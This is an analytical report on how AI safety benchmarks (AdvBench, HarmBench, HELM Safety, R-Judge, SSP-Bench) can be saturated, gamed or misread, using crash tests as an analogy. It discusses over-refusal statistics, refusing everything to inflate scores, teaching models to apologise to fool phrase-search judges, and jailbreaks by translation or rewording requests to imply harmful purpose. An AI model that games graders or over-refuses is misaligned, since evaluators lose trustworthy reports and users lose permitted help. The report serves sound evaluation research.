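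Carmakers strengthened the driver's side on purpose, but not necessarily to mislead anyone. IIHS had encouraged them to start there if it meant improving more vehicles sooner, because every car on the road has a driver and the passenger seat is often empty. IIHS later found that drivers of cars with a good rating were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with a poor one. Federal records don't identify small overlap crashes, so that figure covers all frontal crashes, and the benefit in the kind the test imitates is probably larger. The good rating was accurate for drivers, but a buyer would have been wrong to assume it also covered the passenger.

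### After the passenger's side counted

In October 2017, IIHS began rating the passenger's side and required a good or acceptable rating there for its highest award, the 2018 Top Safety Pick+. The first 13 cars tested this way were midsize models, all with good driver-side ratings. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reports that ten also earned a good rating on the passenger's side, one was acceptable and two were marginal. No car's structure was rated marginal or poor. The most common problem was now the airbags, which left passengers' heads at risk in five cars.

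Going from one good result in seven to ten in thirteen is a large change in 16 months, but the two groups aren't strictly comparable. The first were SUVs from the 2014 to 2016 model years and the second were newer cars, some of which might have been stronger on both sides anyway. Mueller, who ran the tests, did think that some carmakers had reacted to the warning in 2016, since many of the cars had improved passenger airbags that seemed designed to do well in the new test. (They would also have helped in an angled crash test that the government was considering.)

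Older designs kept their faults. The Forester's marginal result still applied to the 2018 model, even though Subaru's Outback was among the best midsize cars. In a later round, five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*. But Gardner Business Media's *5 Small SUVs Get “Good” IIHS Rating, Ford Escape Flunks Test* reports that the Ford Escape was rated poor.

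A car could earn a good rating on both sides even if one side held up worse than the other. The barrier pushed 9 inches into the Mazda 6 on the passenger's side and 5 inches on the driver's, but the car earned a good rating on both because its belts and airbags protected the dummies well.

By 2023, virtually every vehicle that IIHS tested was rated good on both the driver and passenger sides. IIHS's *About our tests* explains that the two tests have been combined into a single small overlap rating since 2024. A carmaker can therefore no longer advertise a small overlap result that leaves out the passenger side.

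### Cheap items and tested items

Both cases are examples of Goodhart's law, but effort shifted in different ways. In Chicago, every pupil sat the test, and the schools apparently concentrated on those who could raise the pass rate with the least effort. The neglected pupils' scores were in the data, so Neal and Schanzenbach could find them. Giving schools credit for those pupils' progress would have changed the incentive without any new test questions.

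Carmakers could put effort into the driver's side, which IIHS tested, or the passenger's side, which it didn't. The driver's side was the more important of the two, and many cars needed substantial changes to do well on it, so carmakers weren't fixing a trivial item to avoid serious work. Exposing the problem required a separate crash test on the passenger's side, because none of the driver-side measurements described that side, however they were weighted.

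The carmakers' case is the closer model for familiar prompts in AI safety tests. Suppose a benchmark has $n$ public prompts, each of which has a reworded twin that isn't in the benchmark. A developer trains its model until it handles every public prompt safely. The model then scores 100%, with or without weights. If it handles a share $t$ of the twins safely, its pass rate over all $2n$ prompts is

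$$\frac{n + tn}{2n} = \frac{1+t}{2},$$

which is 100% if the training carried over completely and 50% if it carried over to none of them. The public score is the same in both cases.

The seven SUVs also show why a developer's training on the public prompts isn't enough reason to assume that $t$ is close to 0. The Encore and the RAV4 had the same good rating, but the Encore's structure was almost equally strong on both sides and the RAV4's was not.

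A car has only one other side, so IIHS could close the gap with one more crash. A prompt can be reworded in an enormous number of ways, and a tester can try only a sample. IIHS already uses a kind of sampling in its roof-strength test, which crushes only one side of the roof. IIHS's *Crashworthiness Evaluation Roof Strength Test Protocol* (2022) has the tester acquire the car first and then, in most cases, pick the side at random. If the two sides look different, the engineers test the one they expect to be weaker. If a carmaker secretly strengthened one side, there would be an even chance that the tester would pick the other. Hidden test items put an AI developer in a similar position.

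## AdvBench and HarmBench: repeated and obvious harmful requests

AdvBench (2023) and HarmBench (2024) are public lists of harmful requests that researchers use to check whether language models refuse. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) reports that over 5,700 papers cite them or datasets derived from them. Anyone can read the requests, so a developer can prepare a model for them. A model can also do well without preparation, because AdvBench repeats many of its requests and the requests in both lists tend to state their harmful purpose in alarming words.

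### What the two lists contain

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) created AdvBench to test a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. They wrote 50 harmful instructions by hand. They then showed a language model without safety training five of these at a time, picked at random, and had it write ten more each time. The published list has 520 instructions, on subjects such as hacking, identity theft and weapons.

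To test a jailbreak, researchers need requests that models refuse without it, and AdvBench supplied them. When Zou and colleagues sent 388 of its requests unaltered to five commercial models, GPT-4 complied with 8%, GPT-3.5 with 1.8%, and Google's PaLM 2 and two versions of Claude with none. Leading models therefore already refused nearly all AdvBench requests when it came out. This is a problem only if someone treats the refusal rate on unaltered requests as a measure of safety.

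Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench* as a broader and more standard test. They modelled its 200 direct requests on AdvBench and on a 2023 competition, but wrote them by hand, using AI companies' usage policies as a guide. They also removed or changed requests that many people might have a good reason to make. HarmBench has 400 text items and another 110 that come with an image.

The requests set inside a longer scenario are probably more dangerous than the direct ones. One author searched Google for answers to 20 random AdvBench requests and 20 random HarmBench scenario requests, and found answers to half of the AdvBench requests but none of the scenario requests. A model that answers a scenario request thus gives the user more than a search engine would. Jailbreaks also succeeded considerably more often on the scenario requests. On this small sample, the HarmBench items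 that matter more are also harder, so a value-weighted score could expose selective effort there.

Later benchmarks borrowed from both lists. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) took 18 of its 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and the 2023 competition. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) took about a tenth of its 313 requests from AdvBench. A model that handles AdvBench well also tends to handle the requests these benchmarks took from it, so good results on all of them are not fully independent evidence.

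Researchers also train models on the lists. HarmBench's rules forbid tuning on its test items or on requests with the same meaning, but the items are public, so compliance depends on researchers' honesty. The rules are also hard to follow exactly. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) used 250 AdvBench requests as training data and checked them against HarmBench before testing on it. The check found no copied requests but some with related purposes, so the paper doesn't claim that the two sets are fully independent.

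### Judging the answers

The simplest judge searches an answer for stock refusal phrases and counts the answer as harmful if it finds none. Chao and colleagues compared this method with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 answers. The phrase search matched the experts' verdict on only 56% of the answers, and it marked 64% of the harmless ones as harmful. HarmBench's own judge, a language model trained for the task, matched the verdict on 78% of the answers, and Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, matched it on 91%.

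The method used to judge answers can greatly change a jailbreak's measured success rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested jailbreaks on three small open models with 50 AdvBench requests. A jailbreak that translates requests into less common languages had a 96.0% success rate when judged by a phrase search, but 2.7% when judged by a language model that checked whether the answers were specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

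Here the phrase search made the models look less safe than they were. It can also make them look safer, because it counts an answer as a refusal if it opens with an apology and then gives the instructions. Mazeika and colleagues included such answers in a preliminary test for judges, and many of the older judges did badly. A developer could improve a model's score on a phrase search just by teaching it to apologise, which would be gaming the grader.

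### Near-copies

Golchin and Wetter measured how much the lists repeat themselves. They used a small language model to turn each request into a vector $u$ that represents its meaning, and compared every pair of requests by cosine similarity,

$$\operatorname{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. A request counts as unique at a given threshold if no other request in the list is that similar to it. For comparison, they drew samples of the same size from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

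At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were near-identical to another request, and over 11% still had a match at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% of the requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the maths problems. HarmBench's 200 direct requests were much less repetitive. At 0.85, 16% of them had a match, compared with 3.5% of the maths problems, and at 0.9 Golchin and Wetter kept all 200 as distinct.

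Golchin and Wetter consider the maths problems a lenient comparison, because nobody expects them to be as varied as real attacks. But the comparison may exaggerate the repetition in AdvBench. Maths problems are little stories about different people and objects, while AdvBench's requests are short sentences that often open the same way, so requests about two different crimes can look alike. They chose their language model partly to limit this effect. The figures at 0.95 and above are more convincing, and a count by subject supports them. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 requests are for bomb-making instructions.

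Some researchers now account for repeated requests. Nguyen and colleagues used a 50-request subset of AdvBench because earlier researchers had removed the duplicates from it. *Chain of Risk* (2026) pools requests from seven sources, including HarmBench, and removes near-copies to avoid giving some sources too much weight. But *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes AdvBench as 520 distinct behaviours with a diverse distribution.

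### Counting each cluster once

Suppose a test has 20 requests. Eight are near-copies that ask how to make a bomb, four are near-copies about identity theft, and the other eight are unrelated to one another. If each group of near-copies counts as one cluster, and so does each unrelated request, the test has ten clusters. A model refuses the identity theft requests and four of the unrelated ones.

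| What the model learns | Score by request | Score by cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 8 of 20 (40%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| To refuse bomb requests | 16 of 20 (80%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| To refuse one more unrelated request | 9 of 20 (45%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

Teaching a model to refuse requests about bombs doubles its score when every request counts equally, because a model that refuses one near-copy will usually refuse the rest. When every cluster of near-copies counts equally, that lesson adds as much to the score as any other. The score by cluster is a value-weighted score in which each request has a weight of one divided by the size of its cluster. After the lesson about bombs, the covariance between weight and passing is −0.1 and the mean weight is 0.5. Dividing the first by the second gives −0.2, so the score by cluster is 20 points lower than the score by request.

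A model that learns to refuse all 24 bomb requests in AdvBench gains 24/520, or 4.6 percentage points. If the 24 counted as one request, it would gain 1/497, or 0.2 points.

Scoring by cluster makes less difference for models that already refuse nearly everything. Golchin and Wetter tested ten models on 207 AdvBench requests, one chosen at random from each cluster at a threshold of 0.9. The models passed 96.1% on average. Since no score can exceed 100%, counting every near-copy could add only about 4 points to that average. A weaker model's score could be distorted more. For example, the version of Grok 4 they tested failed 18% of the 207.

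Near-copies can also be useful because they test whether a model refuses consistently. If a model refuses each of the eight bomb requests independently with 95% probability, the chance that it refuses all eight is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. A tester who tries one of them at random will usually record a pass, but someone who tries all eight has about a one in three chance of getting an answer. For severe harms, it may be better to keep the near-copies and count a cluster as passed only if the model refuses every request in it.

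### Passing by vocabulary

Golchin and Wetter also listed the most common words and phrases in the two sets. Many were openly alarming, such as "steal", "commit identity theft" and "without getting caught". A model could refuse requests containing them by recognising the vocabulary, without working out what the user wants to do.

In safety training, developers train models on harmful requests paired with refusals. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that models then learn to associate refusal with whatever language those requests contain, including harmless parts of it. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports that after a standard form of safety training, a small model refused 98.67% of 150 harmful requests, but also 94.67% of 150 harmless requests that used the same sensitive words.

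That model would score 98.67% on a test made up only of harmful requests. If the test also included an equal number of harmless requests and counted refusals of them as failures, the model would pass only 5.33% of those, and its overall score would fall to 52%. A model that refused everything would get 50%. Chao and colleagues built this check into JailbreakBench by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic.

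When Golchin and Wetter removed the alarming words from the AdvBench requests and implied the harmful purpose instead of stating it, the average attack success rate across the ten models rose from 3.86% to 87.54%. They conclude that the models refused largely because of the wording, and that both AdvBench and HarmBench overestimate safety.

### How far the wording result can be trusted

The reworded requests may no longer have asked for anything harmful, in which case the models were right to answer. The scoring partly addresses this problem. The judge compared each answer with the harmful purpose of the original request, and counted an attack as successful only if the answer was both unsafe for that purpose and usable in practice. If a rewording lost the original purpose, the answer should have counted as safer.

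That safeguard depends on the judge, GPT-5.1, which also reworded the requests and might have missed a change of meaning it had introduced itself. Golchin and Wetter compared GPT-5.1's verdicts on 100 answers with the majority view of three human experts. Its verdicts matched the majority 90% of the time on safety and 94% on practicality, more often than the experts agreed with one another.

Those figures are less impressive than they look, because one verdict was much more common than the other. If 88 of the 100 answers were unsafe, for example, a judge that called every answer unsafe would agree with the experts 88% of the time. The judge's accuracy on the answers that the experts considered safe would be more informative. Even so, judge error could explain a rise of more than 80 points only if the judge were wrong about most of the successful attacks, which 90% agreement makes unlikely.

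The conclusion that vocabulary drives refusals is harder to accept. An alarming word is also evidence of what the user wants, so removing it makes a harmful request harder to recognise, even for a careful human. The rewording also changed more than vocabulary. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) varied harm and alarming words separately. Removing the words left one model's refusal rate on harmful requests at 100% and lowered another's only from 66% to 59%. A more cautious conclusion is that a model's refusal rate on blunt requests is a poor guide to how it handles disguised ones.

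The ten models behaved similarly, including Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. But the leading developers have all released newer models since, and Golchin and Wetter turned off or limited extended reasoning where they could. A model that reasons about a request before answering might detect harm more often. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) offers mixed evidence on this. Two kinds of safety training each brought a small reasoning model to a perfect score on directly stated harmful requests. Both trained versions were less reliable when they had to infer the harm, and they refused 41% and 36% of harmless prompts, up from 1.6% before training.

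Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, a company that supplies human-labelled data and may benefit commercially if developers lose confidence in free public datasets. This possible conflict of interest matters little for the duplication figures, which anyone can check because both lists are public. It matters more for the wording result, which depends on many choices about how to reword requests and judge answers, so an independent replication of that result would be useful.

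### Whether plain requests are still worth testing

Golchin and Wetter argue that even attackers with little skill rarely state their purpose so openly. They don't support this with a sample of real harmful requests, though it is plausible for people who expect a refusal. Careless or distressed people may well ask bluntly, and a model that fails to refuse blunt requests will help them.

Some models also still do worse than others on plain requests. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed none of the 207 AdvBench requests, while Llama 3.3 70B failed 10% and Grok 4 failed 18%. On HarmBench's direct requests, GPT-4o failed 0.5% and Grok 4 failed 36%. The most cautious models have nearly saturated these lists, but a regulator or customer could still use them to learn something about the others.

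A model with a perfect score can still fail, because most models choose their words partly at random and may answer a request they refused a moment earlier. Nguyen and colleagues sent the 50 plain AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, which gave no harmful answers when they asked each question once. When they asked each question 100 times, half the requests drew at least one answer that their stricter judge rated harmful. One of the researchers read the answers and put the share at about 42%. This was only one model, and current models may be much more consistent.

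The arithmetic applies to any model that fails occasionally. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability $p$ each time, independently, the chance of at least one in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If $p$ is 1%, a tester who asks 50 different questions once each has a 60% chance of seeing no failures, while a user who asks the same question 90 times has about a 60% chance of getting a harmful answer. Repeating plain requests is therefore a simple way to make an easy test harder, and it requires no new items.

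### Easy requests and developers' intentions

Easy items let a model pass a test with little effort, but their presence doesn't show that a developer exploited them. For example, GPT-4 and Claude refused nearly all of AdvBench's requests in the study that introduced it. Their developers could not yet have trained on the list, so ordinary safety training was enough to produce those refusals.

Golchin and Wetter also suggest that developers' internal tests and training probably rely on the same alarming words, since the models did well on those tests but failed the reworded requests. This result is weak evidence about how developers test and train their models, because a model trained on a wide range of harmful requests could also fail to recognise a well-disguised one, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have built harder private test sets.

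The wording result also doesn't measure how much models benefit from familiarity with the public lists, because the reworded requests were both new and disguised. To measure familiarity alone, a tester would have to write new requests that are as blunt as AdvBench's and cover the same subjects.

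## HELM Safety and R-Judge: what an average and a scoring rule can hide

HELM Safety averages HarmBench with four other datasets. Nearly every model does well on those four, so a model can do badly on HarmBench and still get a high overall score. R-Judge tests whether a model can recognise dangerous behaviour by AI agents. Its scoring formula gives a fairly good score to a model that calls everything unsafe.

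### How the average dilutes HarmBench

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combines HarmBench with four other datasets to cover different risks. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 blunt requests that any model should refuse, and AnthropicRedTeam is a large set of attempts to draw out harmful answers. XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, and BBQ is a multiple-choice test of social bias. A model gets a score between 0 and 1 on each dataset, and its overall score is the mean of the five.

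The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, took the scores of six well-known models from the leaderboard in November 2025. The third column here is the average of its figures for the four datasets other than HarmBench.

| Model | HarmBench | Mean of the other four | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
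| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

The overall score ranks these models in almost the same order as HarmBench does, because the models score nearly the same on the other datasets. But it makes the differences look much smaller. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 by 58 points on HarmBench and by only 14 points overall.

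Stewart and colleagues wanted to know what the leaderboard reveals about refusing harmful requests, so they set aside BBQ and the harmless part of XSTest. That left HarmBench, with its average pass rate of 67%, and the three saturated sets with pass rates between 92% and 94%. If a model passes 93% of each saturated set and a share $h$ of HarmBench, its mean over the four is

$$\frac{3 \times 0.93 + h}{4} = 0.6975 + 0.25h.$$

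With $h = 0.67$, the mean is 86.5%, although the model fails a third of HarmBench. Fixing every remaining failure in the three saturated sets would add 5.25 points to the mean. A developer would have to raise the model's HarmBench pass rate by 21 points to get the same gain.

Averaging dataset scores also gives more weight to each item in a smaller dataset. In the published five-part score, each of the 100 requests in SimpleSafetyTests is worth 0.2 points and each of HarmBench's 400 items is worth 0.05. Fixing a model's response to one blunt SimpleSafetyTests request therefore raises the score four times as much as fixing its response to one HarmBench item. A developer could exploit this, but there is no sign in the scores that anyone did. The strongest models also have almost nothing left to gain on SimpleSafetyTests.

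Even HarmBench is easier on this leaderboard than it could be. Mazeika and colleagues designed it for use with 16 attack methods, but HELM Safety sends each request unmodified. When Kaiyom and colleagues added machine-generated jailbreak text to the requests, nine models' scores fell by about a quarter on average, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 0.63 to 0.28. The overall score excludes those results. Kaiyom and colleagues also warned in 2024 that high scores at the top of the leaderboard pointed to saturation and a need for harder tests.

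The leaderboard won't get harder now, because Stanford CRFM stopped adding evaluations in June 2026, according to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*. The newest models in the audit by Stewart and colleagues, such as GPT-5.1, date from November 2025.

### Whether HarmBench measures one trait

Only HarmBench still separates the models, so it matters what its score means. Stewart and colleagues tested whether it measures a single trait, a general tendency to refuse harmful requests. If it does, one number per model and the properties of each item should be enough to predict which items the model passes.

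They took the answers of 81 models to 398 HarmBench items, hid a fifth of them, fitted an item response model to the rest, and used it to predict the hidden answers. To grade the predictions they used log-loss,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln q_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that the fitted model gave to what actually happened in hidden answer $i$. Lower is better, and $e^{-L}$ is a kind of average of those probabilities. Someone who knew only the overall pass rate, and predicted a 67% chance of a pass every time, would get a log-loss of about 0.63, which corresponds to an average of 53%.

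The log-loss was 0.470 (62%) with one trait per model. It fell to 0.258 (77%) with three traits, one each for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text.

That comparison makes the single trait look worse than it is. A simpler one-trait version, which assumes that all items discriminate equally well, had a log-loss of 0.330. The version that scored 0.470 can represent everything the simpler one can, so it probably did worse because it fitted noise. The best one-trait version, which Stewart and colleagues use for their main comparison, reached 0.322 (72%). The three-trait model still beat it in all five random splits of the data, so the evidence against a single trait is good, but the improvement is only from 72% to 77%.

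Much of the improvement comes from copyright. A model's performance on direct requests correlated at 0.785 with its performance on scenario requests, but its performance on copyright items correlated at only 0.451 with direct requests and 0.603 with scenario requests. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, separating direct from scenario requests lowered the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. They suggest that whether a model reproduces a song depends mostly on whether it memorised the song in training, which has little to do with recognising danger.

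Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) points to the same conclusion, using different data. Ai2, a nonprofit AI research institute, analysed the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, using software that had no information about what each benchmark was for. The analysis found two main abilities, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning. HarmBench's direct and scenario requests were closely related to safety, and its copyright requests much less so. All of the models came out by March 2025, so newer ones might behave differently.

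The mixture matters because 100 of HarmBench's 400 items test copyright. Suppose one model reproduces copyrighted text in all 100 of these but refuses the other 300 harmful requests. A second model refuses every copyright request but helps with 100 of the other 300. Both score 75%. If a copyright item has weight 1 and every other item has weight 10, the first model's value-weighted score is 97% and the second's is 68%. A developer could therefore raise a HarmBench score by up to 25 points with a good filter for song lyrics and book passages.

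Ai2's method also identifies the questions that best separate safe models from unsafe ones. Using only the most informative 10% of questions produced nearly the same ranking of models as using all of them. But Ai2 acknowledges that someone could use the method's estimates to remove those questions, leaving a weaker test that an unsafe model could pass.

### Comparing developers item by item

If a developer had trained its models on particular HarmBench requests, those models should pass them more often than equally cautious models from other developers. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning, which means that two groups matched for overall ability have different chances of passing an item.

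Stewart and colleagues looked for it between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated tendency to refuse, and compared the two developers within each band. For a given item and band $s$, let $A_s$ and $B_s$ be the numbers of OpenAI models that pass and fail, $C_s$ and $D_s$ the same numbers for Anthropic, and $N_s$ the total. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio combines the bands:

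$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_s A_s D_s / N_s}{\sum_s B_s C_s / N_s}.$$

A ratio of 1 means no difference. If there were only one band, and eight of ten OpenAI models and two of four Anthropic models in it passed, the ratio would be (8 × 2)/(2 × 2) = 4.

Among 398 items, a few large differences will arise by chance. To allow for this, Stewart and colleagues simulated 5,000 tables of answers in which the developer made no difference, and recorded the largest difference in each. They flagged a real item only if its difference was bigger than the largest one in 95% of the simulations. This flagged 13 items, and a second statistical method flagged 17.

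When they matched models separately on direct, scenario and copyright requests, the flags fell to one and two. The two hypothetical models that both score 75% show how this can happen. Matching on the total score treats them as equally cautious, so the first looks unusually bad at every copyright item and the second unusually good, even if neither developer trained on any individual item. The second model's copyright answers look normal when compared with those of other models that also refuse copyright requests.

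The flags don't prove targeted training. Two companies may have different policies on song lyrics or hacking tools, and cybercrime was the only subject where several flags remained after matching by subject. The groups were also small. Models from one developer share training data and methods, so 11 Anthropic models provide less evidence than 11 unrelated ones would.

But the disappearance of most flags doesn't prove that developers took no shortcuts, either. If a developer had deliberately trained on all 100 copyright requests, its models' overall copyright scores would have risen, and matching on those scores would have hidden the effect. A comparison of two developers also can't detect a shortcut that both took.

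### Safety scores that follow general ability

A developer can also raise some safety scores without doing any safety work, by making its model more capable. BBQ, which supplies a fifth of the HELM Safety average, is the clearest case. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it relies on stereotypes or because it reasons badly.

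*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that BBQ accuracy ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other tests of bias. Ai2 found that BBQ scores had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and almost none with safety. The six models in the earlier table all scored at least 0.93 on BBQ, so it now mostly adds a high score to every model's average.

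General ability can also lower a safety score. WMDP tests dangerous knowledge about biology, chemistry and hacking, and counts wrong answers as safe. Ai2 found a correlation of −0.89 between WMDP scores and general reasoning.

AgentHarm, which tests whether an AI agent will carry out harmful tasks, similarly counts a failed attempt as safe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models. The score measures only how much of each harmful task the agent completed, so it can't show on its own whether the model refused the tasks or tried and failed.

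### R-Judge and always answering "unsafe"

In R-Judge, a model labels written records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues checked what score a model could get without reading the records. Of the 571 records in the current release, 301 are unsafe, a share of $p = 0.527$.

The benchmark's main score is F1, which combines two proportions. Precision $P$ is the share of records the model calls unsafe that really are unsafe, and recall $R$ is the share of unsafe records that it catches. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$. A model that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, so $R = 1$, and it is right whenever a record happens to be unsafe, so $P = p$. Its score is

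$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p} = \frac{2 \times 0.527}{1.527} = 0.690.$$

Five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five distinguished safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Balanced accuracy removes this advantage. It averages the share of unsafe records and the share of safe records that a model labels correctly. Always answering "unsafe" gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. The next table compares that strategy with two real models. The recall figures for both models and the F1 score for Llama 3.1 8B are approximations calculated from the other published results.

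| | Unsafe records labelled correctly | Safe records labelled correctly | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 100% | 0% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 100% | 4% | about 0.70 | 0.52 |
| o3-mini | about 55% | 97% | 0.70 | 0.76 |

Llama 3.1 8B and o3-mini have almost identical F1 scores, but Llama labelled nearly every record unsafe, while o3-mini almost never labelled a safe record unsafe and missed nearly half of the unsafe ones. Llama's result probably reflects weak judgement, since there is no evidence that Meta trained it to answer this way.

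The choice of metric also affects whether R-Judge seems to measure general ability. Across 20 models, balanced accuracy correlated at 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but the share of safe records labelled correctly correlated at only 0.16.

### Refusing everything

Always answering "unsafe" gets a higher F1 score as $p$, the share of unsafe items, rises. It would get an F1 of 0.95 at $p = 0.9$ and a perfect score at $p = 1$. Similarly, a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests.

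Refusing everything is the easiest way to pass such a test, because it takes one crude change in behaviour, whereas teaching a model to recognise harm takes separate work for each kind. No company would sell a model that never answers, but one that refuses anything close to a sensitive subject could get much of the same benefit.

In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off with new prompts. They used a language model to write harmful requests, many based on real incidents involving AI, and harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Two human annotators checked 200 of the harmless questions, and both judged 198 of them harmless. These are the results for seven of the 24 models.

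| Model | Harmful prompts handled safely | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.4% | 87.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.3% | 67.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99.1% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.9% | 92.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.2% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.5% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.7% | 98.7% |

Deniz and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.836 between handling harmful prompts safely and refusing harmless ones. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models handled 98% to 99% of the harmful prompts safely but answered only about 78% to 84% of the harmless ones.

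The exact correlation is uncertain. Ranking all 24 models by the scores in the paper's main results gives about 0.77. Some safety figures also conflict, with Gemma 3 27B at 85.5% in one table and 13.5% in another, both from the same judge. The Qwen example is safer to rely on because its figures are nearly the same in both tables. Using existing benchmarks, Desai and colleagues also found that models with higher refusal scores tended to do worse on over-refusal tests.

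The correlation among existing models doesn't prove that safety requires over-refusal, since GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each did well on both harmful and harmless prompts. A high refusal rate on harmless prompts also doesn't show a developer's motive, because a company may prefer a cautious model for legal or commercial reasons.

Deniz and colleagues also found that averaging can hide which models refuse reliably. Their group's older leaderboard averages nine safety tests. Seven measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and two use software to scan its answers for offensive language. The seven refusal tests ranked models much as the new harmful prompts did (a rank correlation of 0.67). The average of all nine had a correlation of about zero with the new prompts, because the two scanning tests tended to rank models the opposite way.

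### How much the harmless requests count

The usual reply is that benchmarks can include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, as JailbreakBench and XSTest do. The suite that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed also covers over-refusal. The penalty for refusing everything then depends on the weight given to the harmless requests.

In HELM Safety they have little. About half of XSTest is harmless, and XSTest is one dataset of five, so harmless requests make up about a tenth of the overall score. Suppose a model refuses every open-ended request but scores 0.96 on BBQ's multiple-choice questions, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did. It would get 1.00 on three datasets and about 0.50 on XSTest, if the judges gave no credit for refusing harmless requests. Its overall score would be

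$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 + 0.50 + 0.96}{5} = 0.89.$$

A model that refused every request would therefore rank above DeepSeek R1 and Grok 4. WildJailbreak, one of the benchmarks in Ai2's study, has a similar weakness. Only 250 of its 2,250 items are harmless, so a model that refused everything would pass the other 2,000, or 89% of the total.

More generally, let $b$ be the weight on harmless requests, $s$ the share of harmful requests that a model handles safely and $c$ the share of harmless ones that it answers. The model's score is $(1-b)s + bc$. With SSP-Bench's figures, Qwen 3.5 27B scores 97.6% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 93.6% when $b$ is 0.1, but Qwen scores 91.5% and Haiku 95.0% when $b$ is 0.5. They tie at $b = 0.31$. Balanced accuracy sets $b$ at 0.5, which is reasonable for judging whether a model can tell the two kinds of request apart. A company whose users rarely ask for anything harmful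 might put more weight on harmless requests, and someone testing whether models help with biological weapons might put less.

The HELM Safety versions of HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and AnthropicRedTeam have no harmless counterparts to their harmful prompts, so a score from any one of them doesn't measure over-refusal. The AgentHarm score that Wang and colleagues used doesn't measure it either.

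To see whether blanket refusal explained the AgentHarm results, Wang and colleagues ran XSTest on most of their models. All of them refused at least 83% of its harmful requests, so those items hardly separated the models, but refusal rates on the harmless requests ranged from 0% to 60%. Among the 17 models with both sets of results, the correlation between AgentHarm safety and refusing harmless requests was about zero after adjusting for general knowledge. A sample this small could miss a moderate correlation, but the highest AgentHarm scores probably don't come mainly from models that refuse everything.

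## OpenAI and Anthropic system cards: replacing saturated safety tests with harder ones

When a developer releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's safeguards and its results on the developer's own tests. Many of those tests are private, so outsiders can't read the prompts as they can with AdvBench or HarmBench. Private tests saturate too, and OpenAI has replaced its old test of forbidden content with a harder one, built around conversations that its models handled badly. Easy items can't inflate the new scores much, but this way of choosing items makes the scores hard to compare and a poor measure of how often a model fails in ordinary use.

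### OpenAI's standard set and its replacement

The older test, the standard disallowed-content set, consists of requests for things that OpenAI's policies forbid, such as hateful content or advice on breaking the law. A language model grades the answers, and the score is the share that don't violate the policies. OpenAI wrote in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that its recent models had saturated this set, that the results no longer gave a useful signal of progress, and that it would soon stop publishing them.

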